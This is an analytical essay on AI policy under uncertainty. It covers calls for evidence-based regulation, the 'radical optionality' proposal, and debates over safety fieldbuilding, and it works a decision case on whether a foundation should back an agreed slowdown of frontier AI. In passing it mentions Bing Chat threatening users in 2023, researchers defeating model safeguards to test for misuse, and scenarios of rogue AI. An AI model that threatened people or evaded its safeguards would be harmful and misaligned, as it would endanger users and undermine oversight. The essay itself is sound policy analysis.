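Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence of harm before a legislator imposes any requirement can stop anyone from collecting that evidence. Some people make this demand even of a duty to report. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company dealt with the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies against writing down the dangers they discover, because the documents could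 be used against them in court. If nobody has to record or disclose risks, a lack of evidence may be a poor guide to whether the risks exist.

A good record can also mislead people. Casper and colleagues note that nine successful launches before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Their main historical comparison is with tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Companies used similar arguments to delay action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco play down the dangers of smoking as its head of research, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

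But by 1965 the evidence against smoking was already strong. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that it caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether licensing AI would do more good than harm. The tobacco story is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research into its own product, but it doesn't show that the legislator would be wrong to want more research into her bill.

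Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals, such as registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one. California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of the others.

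SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but his veto also blocked the bill's annual audits, which would have produced some evidence. The legislator could avoid this by putting licences and reporting duties in separate bills, so that the dispute over licences doesn't hold up the reporting.

Many companies already test their models before release, but outsiders can't interpret those tests without knowing who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. A law could require companies to disclose this. Tests before release also reveal little about what people later do with a model, so a government could collect reports of actual harm, as the United States has begun to do for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

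Independent researchers who want to find out whether criminals could misuse a model often have to defeat its safeguards, which breaks many companies' terms of service and may get the researchers banned or sued. Hundreds of researchers and advocates have asked for legal protection for people who do this in good faith and report the flaws responsibly. Some security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have such protection.

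Most of these measures would give the legislator more evidence about the dangers of AI than about the dangers of licensing. If she is worried that officials will abuse their power, she needs evidence about officials. Her trial could require the licensing agency to publish its reasons for each refusal, its meetings with companies, and the jobs its staff take when they leave.

### Radical optionality

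Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to centre their AI policy on such measures. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", a government would avoid strict rules for now while quickly acquiring the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well later.

They make four assumptions. There is a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that such AI will arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It will matter so much for national security that some government oversight is inevitable. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start.

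In an earlier draft, Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of such AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published essay no longer lists this assumption but still relies on something like it. They say they prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm to treating changes as harmful until proven harmless. A reader who doesn't share this preference could accept all four assumptions and still want strict rules now.

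Their recommendations include reporting duties, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. They also want the US Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has decided on a national approach. They claim that these policies would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, so the main cost would be public money. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited amounts of it, because the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure.

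The claim about burdens is convincing for an occasional email but less so for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are "not quite as light-touch". They also acknowledge that badly designed reporting rules could become onerous. Even a measure that places little burden on companies can have large effects on everyone else.

The argument about spending leaves out the chance of harm. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good. If it otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its expected value is −10 units. Winter and Bullock warn governments about counterproductive measures, but someone who seriously doubts whether a measure would do more good than harm may not be able to recognise a counterproductive one.

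They would also spend almost unlimited political capital, which is much scarcer for the legislator than money is for a treasury. If she uses her colleagues' goodwill to get an agency funded, she may not have enough left to pass the law the agency is supposed to enforce.

### Who would use the new powers

A company that delays building a factory can usually expect to make the later decision itself, but the legislator would be creating powers for officials she may never meet. Suppose a careful official would use a power to do 20 units of good, while a reckless or corrupt one would use it to do 40 units of harm. The power is worth creating only if the chance of getting a careful official is above two-thirds. So an extra option can make things worse, even if creating it takes no resources.

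Winter and Bullock discuss this objection and admit that officials with new powers may be too eager to use them. They rely on elected politicians to keep the officials in check, and they leave broad emergency powers out of their proposal. They think the US Department of War abused such powers to punish Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation, though they grant that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They instead favor abilities that help a government protect people more than they help it threaten them, such as skill at testing models.

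That is a sensible way to choose, and it suggests that the legislator should be more willing to fund testers than to let officials order changes to a model. But elected politicians can't keep the officials in check if the politicians themselves are abusing the power. In a comment on Bullock (2026), a shorter statement of the proposal, one reader describes a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees much of the technology industry, at will. The reader thinks this makes it very difficult to build the expert staff that the proposal needs.

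AI companies could also gain too much influence over the new bodies. Few people outside these companies understand the most advanced models, so an agency will have to hire from the companies and depend on them for access to the models. Its staff may hope to return to much higher salaries at these companies. Legislators could bar them from working for an AI company for two years after they leave, but fewer of the best candidates would then apply.

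Postponing substantive rules suits the industry. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies covered by the Commerce Department's reporting rule did not object to its basic idea, and some leading companies have asked for audits. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented radical optionality in *Import AI 456* as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. Bullock expects companies to benefit in the long run, because they will be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands regulation.

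A policy can suit companies and still be good for everyone else. Companies would probably support these measures if they thought them cheap and useful, but they would also support them to avoid licences, so the legislator can't infer much from their support. She should instead check whether the plan specifies when the postponement will end.

The proposal is weak on this point. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready "if it ever becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but they don't say what would make it clear. They recommend conditional rules without proposing a condition for any strict rule, and Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when the time has come. A tobacco company in 1965 would have welcomed a promise to regulate cigarettes once the need was clear, because it could have kept disputing the need. The legislator could accept most of the proposal and add a finding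 that would bring her licensing law into force, along with a date by which somebody independent must look for it.

### Whether more capacity is good at all

DiGiovanni has a more basic objection. Keeping options open improves the long-run future only if people later choose well among them and the attempt to keep them open doesn't close off something better. He thinks we know too little about that future to be confident of either.

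Suppose a well-staffed AI agency would make a future under rogue AI 11 percentage points less likely. Ten of those points would go to a future under benevolent humans, which is better than one under rogue AI, and one point to a future under malevolent humans, which is worse. We could be sure of this ranking and still not know whether the agency would do good or harm overall. If the benevolent future could be anywhere from 1 to 100 units better than the rogue one, and the malevolent future anywhere from 1 to 100 units worse, the agency's expected effect ranges from −0.9 to almost +10 units.

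Doubt about one goal can also lead to doubt about others. Someone who can't tell whether the survival of human civilisation would be good overall can't easily claim that it would be good to make our descendants richer or wiser. Even saving money until more is known can backfire, because other donors may copy the one who waits and neglect a project that could only have succeeded this year.

AI safety has had its own version of this dispute, over "capacity-building" or "fieldbuilding", which means work such as recruiting and training new researchers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that many people now joining the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding groups that bring in others, or by joining such groups early. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Coefficient Giving surveyed several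 hundred people in the field, and more than 60% said that a particular project of this kind was among the main influences on their career choice.

The survey suggests that fieldbuilding brings people into the field, though the funder was partly assessing its own grants and would have missed people who had left to build more powerful AI. The survey can't show that bringing people in is good, because someone who recruits ten researchers may multiply her effect by ten whether the work helps or harms.

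Some critics think that capacity-building has done more harm than good so far. Loosely speaking, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of early efforts to make talented people take the risks of AI seriously. If those efforts are partly responsible for three of the leading AI companies, they may have brought dangerous AI much closer. Defenders reply that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including the whole movement that now works on catastrophic risks and its long public record of warning about them. They also doubt that the companies sped up AI enough to outweigh these benefits.

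The defenders are right to ask for consistent counting, but that doesn't tell us the total effect. The total depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without those companies and what people would have done with the extra time, and nobody knows either. DeepMind started in 2010, and well-informed people still disagree about whether the efforts that helped produce it were good. The legislator shouldn't expect a three-year trial to reveal her agency's total effect.

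Another defence of training programmes is that they can raise the proportion of people working on safety, even if half their graduates speed up AI. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on making it safe, a programme that sends 500 graduates to each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this helps only if the ratio is what matters. The programme does harm if the 500 extra developers make dangerous AI arrive sooner and the safety researchers needed the lost time more than they needed 500 new colleagues.

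Some people in the dispute prefer to judge each kind of capacity-building separately. They expect harm from projects that lead people into jobs where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good from projects that lead people into jobs where they are rewarded for helping others understand what is going on. The legislator could apply this to her agency, for example by judging inspectors on the accuracy of their published findings rather than on how many companies they approve or punish.

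DiGiovanni could still say that she doesn't know how a good agency would affect the distant future. One reply is that broad improvements have a good record. Someone in 1800 who promoted peace, careful thought and better institutions would probably have helped people over the next two centuries without foreseeing much of what happened. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but considers it weak, because the distant future may be too unlike those two centuries.

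One can also answer DiGiovanni without precise values. In the example of the three futures, the agency does good across the whole range if the benevolent future is more than 10 units better than the rogue one. Someone with grounds for believing this doesn't need to know whether the difference is 20 units or 90. But DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has such grounds.

The legislator can answer DiGiovanni's objection better if she claims less. If she mainly wants to protect people who will be alive in the next few decades, she can look for evidence on whether a reporting rule would help officials notice a dangerous model in time. She can't set the objection aside this way if she cares equally about everyone who will ever live. But the objection applies just as much to leaving the agency without staff or money, so it gives her no reason to prefer that.

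## A worked case: backing an agreed slowdown of frontier AI

In December 2026, the director of a foundation must decide how to respond to proposals to slow the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. She could campaign now for an agreed slowdown, wait a year before deciding, or fund only the tools that governments and companies would need to carry one out. Unlike the legislator, she has no vote and can only make a slowdown a little more likely or a little better designed. Here, G is therefore the good her support would do and L the harm, on a scale where each is 100.

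### From an open letter to a speed limit

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

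People with different views could therefore sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, so the letter doesn't show what most employees think.

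Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the signers. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though they needn't stop training them. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, to check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify it.

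His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.

A rule like this has little effect until progress becomes very fast. If companies took two years to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait would lengthen the interval by about 12%. If automated research cut the interval to 30 days, the same wait would make the interval four times as long. These figures are upper limits, since a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

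### How companies and governments responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a dangerous model is a different policy from slowing research, because it would keep the model away from criminals but its developer could still use it to build a more dangerous one.

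The companies have since done some of what they promised. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier the same month, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google released four between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost that is hostile to Amodei. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

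President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China.

The two governments are still talking about AI, but none of the measures described here would slow anyone's research. In September they agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump,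 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

American politics may change sooner. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, which goes much further than what Amodei wants.

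### What people could do with the time

Few people concerned about AI had seriously considered slowing it down when Katja Grace published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* in 2022. She pointed out that societies have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning, and she doubted that competition made this impossible for AI.

Nora Belrose responded to the growing movement for a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued, among other things, that safety researchers learn by experimenting on the newest models, so during a pause they would have to keep studying old ones and might learn little about later systems.

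Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he says today's models offer an almost endless supply of insights. If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous, and they used the time well, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

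Both Amodei and Belrose think that extra time is worth more when the models are advanced enough to teach researchers something. Using up the world's patience for a slowdown too early would be a mistake. Bostrom's plan for a brief pause just before full deployment also implies that a slowdown should come late. But nobody has tried a year of slower progress, so Amodei's estimate of what it would achieve is still a judgement, and he runs a company that would carry out much of the research.

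A slowdown could also give governments time to pass laws and reach agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei conceding that laws can take a long time to pass while AI advances quickly. Agreements between states can take even longer. Almost two months after Trump and Xi agreed on their safety channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

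### How a slowdown could backfire

Less careful developers might catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and, according to Freedom Bunker, rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the Americans would make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so a lead of six to twelve months would shrink to between zero and six.

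The American lead is too short to provide the year or two that the plan aims to gain, so China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their lead and credits US export controls with helping them do so. Those controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. The US restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

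Mowshowitz is less worried about China than Amodei is because he thinks the American lead is larger, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further itself. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country joined. If fear of China is the main objection to a pause, a verified agreement would remove it. But Amodei also opposes a pause because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and people can build it safely, and those reasons would remain.

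Belrose also warned that progress might resume in a jump. During a ban on training larger models, companies could still buy chips and improve their methods. If the computing power available to them doubled every six months, then after a one-year ban they could train a model using four times as much computing power as the last one, without first training an intermediate model that might have revealed a problem. A speed limit is less likely to cause such a jump than a complete halt, particularly if governments lift it gradually. Musk's alternative could make the problem worse, since companies would keep improving their models out of public view.

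A slowdown would give power to whoever enforced it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company is winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has nearly the opposite worry. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply. A law could satisfy Karpf by taking the decision away from Amodei, but it would give officials more of the power Le Pogam fears.

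Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. The timing justifies checking Amodei's claims, but not dismissing them.

Finally, a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all of those deaths, and a slowdown postponed this by a year. The slowdown would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, the threshold would be about 0.01 points. Whether someone can accept the delay therefore depends on how much safer they expect it to make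 AI, which will be little if they expect companies to waste the time.

### What a year could reveal

The director could learn something about most of these mechanisms by the end of 2027. Anthropic says it delayed its next model to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Once the model is trained, outside evaluators could report whether the extra weeks helped. They would need enough access to find out and the freedom to publish disappointing results.

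She could also check whether Anthropic's competitors gained ground during the delay, but that would be weak evidence about an agreed slowdown, in which they would slow down too. A six-week delay is also too short to show whether progress resumes with a jump, since the usual gap between models varies by more than that. Better evidence on China might come from the talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If China let foreign inspectors check even one data centre in 2027, catching up would look less likely.

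It will take much longer to learn whether officials would abuse their power to limit AI. Learning how a slowdown would affect the distant future will also take much longer, if it is possible at all.

If a year of evidence settled the near-term questions with 90% accuracy, and near-term effects had the same sign as total effects in 70% of cases, the signal accuracy would be 0.66. If the signs matched in 80% of cases, it would be 0.74. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument will think these percentages have no basis, so the model gives her no reason to wait for the evidence.

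### How much would survive the year

For a slowdown, the retained share k depends partly on when AI can build its successors without human help, because a limit on progress imposed after that might be too late. Under the earlier formula, a director whose median estimate for that point is two years away loses 29% of the expected effect by waiting one year, while a director whose median is ten years away loses 7%.

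The other part of k is political, and it could raise or lower k. The people who signed the July letter disagree about what should follow it, and their coalition may not last. But the new Congress might give a campaign a better chance in 2027 than it has now, even as the technical deadline gets closer. If the median is two years and support would be 20% more effective next year, k is about 0.85. If support would instead be only 57% as effective, k is about 0.4.

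### What could be undone

A government can end a slowdown quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored access. But the government couldn't give a company back the lead it had lost to a rival, or bring back people who died waiting for a cure. An agency with power over the industry might also resist giving up that power.

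If each country in an agreement can resume full-speed development overnight, none can rely much on the others' restraint. Making the agreement harder to leave would make it more credible, but also harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

The permanent effects of going ahead at full speed don't belong in u, because G already includes them, and so does k if they happen during the wait.

### What the director's own delay would change

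AI companies will keep working for another year if the director waits, but k already includes that loss. The effect of waiting itself, w, covers how other people would respond to her delay. Opponents of a slowdown might cite her caution, for example, or Congress might pass a worse bill without her advice. But one foundation's delay probably won't change the behaviour of OpenAI or China, so w is likely to be small compared with 100 unless her support is unusually important to the campaign.

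### Building the tools first

As the July letter suggests, the director could avoid choosing between a slowdown and a delay by helping governments prepare to slow AI without asking them to do it. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on both. These are two of the *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in the published summary.

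Verification could change what companies want to do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says each company would like everyone to slow down, but none can do so alone without falling behind. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose its payoff is 3 if both slow down, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races, and 1 if both race. Racing then adds 1 to its payoff whether its rival slows down or races.

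But Grace argued in 2022 that winning such a race might be a disaster for the winner too. If racing by either company adds a risk that lowers each one's payoff by 2 units, the payoffs become 3 for slowing together, 2 for racing alone, −2 for slowing alone, and −1 if both race. Now a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Evaluators who can confirm what the rival is doing could change its decision, but they couldn't persuade a company that thinks the danger is imaginary.

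Building the tools might also commit people to a slowdown when they have only agreed to make one possible. Once an agency has inspectors and a budget, its staff have a reason to use them. Amodei endorsed the tools in July and called for a slowdown less than seven weeks later, which shows how quickly someone who supports preparing for a slowdown can come to support one. But he gave new reasons, including an investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR published in between, so his example doesn't prove that the letter was a disguised commitment.

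The opposite danger is that companies will support the tools but never use them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, doubted that the security and oversight mentioned in the letter would help once AI could improve itself.

The director could reduce both risks by backing tools that come with a condition for their use. Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer and other developers pause some of their work and investigate before resuming. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors. Although a failed test wouldn't show that pausing makes things better, a plan like this would at least define what starts the slowdown.

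### Two sets of inputs

The figures below are illustrative. In both sets, the director's support for a slowdown has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. All the other figures differ between the two sets.

| Input | Urgent set | Patient set |
|---|---|---|
| Signal accuracy after a year (q) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Retained share after a year (k) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
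| Reversible share (u) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effect of waiting itself (w) | −2 | +1 |
| Value of acting now | 15 | 14 |
| Value of waiting a year | 6 | 28 |

With the urgent set, acting now is worth 10 units before she counts the option to withdraw after a bad signal. That option would add 10 if withdrawing undid everything, but it undoes only half, so it adds 5, for a total of 15. Waiting would be worth 20 if the slowdown kept its full effect, but it keeps only 40%, and the delay does 2 units of harm, so waiting is worth 6. The patient set assumes better evidence and much smaller losses from delay, which makes waiting worth twice as much as acting.

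To find out which difference matters most, she can exchange one input at a time between the sets.

| Input exchanged | Urgent set: act now / wait | Patient set: act now / wait |
|---|---|---|
| q | 20 / 10 | 12 / 19 |
| k | 15 / 16 | 14 / 13 |
| u | 12 / 6 | 20 / 28 |
| w | 15 / 9 | 14 / 25 |

Only k reverses the decision, and it does so in both sets. Waiting is better under the urgent set if k is above 0.85, and acting is better under the patient set if k is below about 0.43. Between those values, the decision also depends on the other inputs.

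This result depends on odds close to even. If the chance of doing good were 75%, neither set's evidence could usefully change her mind, and she should act now in both cases. If it were 45%, she should wait in both cases. So k determines whether people who think the slowdown is slightly more likely to help than to harm should act now or wait, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Belrose and Soares.

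Building the tools first would help in both sets. In the urgent set, with a two-year median, the tools could make a later slowdown easier to start but couldn't move the technical deadline. If next year's politics were no better than today's, they could therefore raise k to 0.71 at most. Waiting would then be worth about 12, twice as much as before but still less than acting now. In the patient set, the tools might raise k from 0.9 to 1, and waiting would be worth 31 instead of 28. But that advantage would disappear if having the tools created more than a 15% chance that the slowdown would go ahead regardless of the evidence.

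The director can investigate k before she commits to a year's delay. She can ask people inside the companies how much of their research still needs humans, and ask congressional staff whether her support would count for more now or after January. Even with a two-year median, spending a month on those questions would reduce the slowdown's expected effect by only about 3%.
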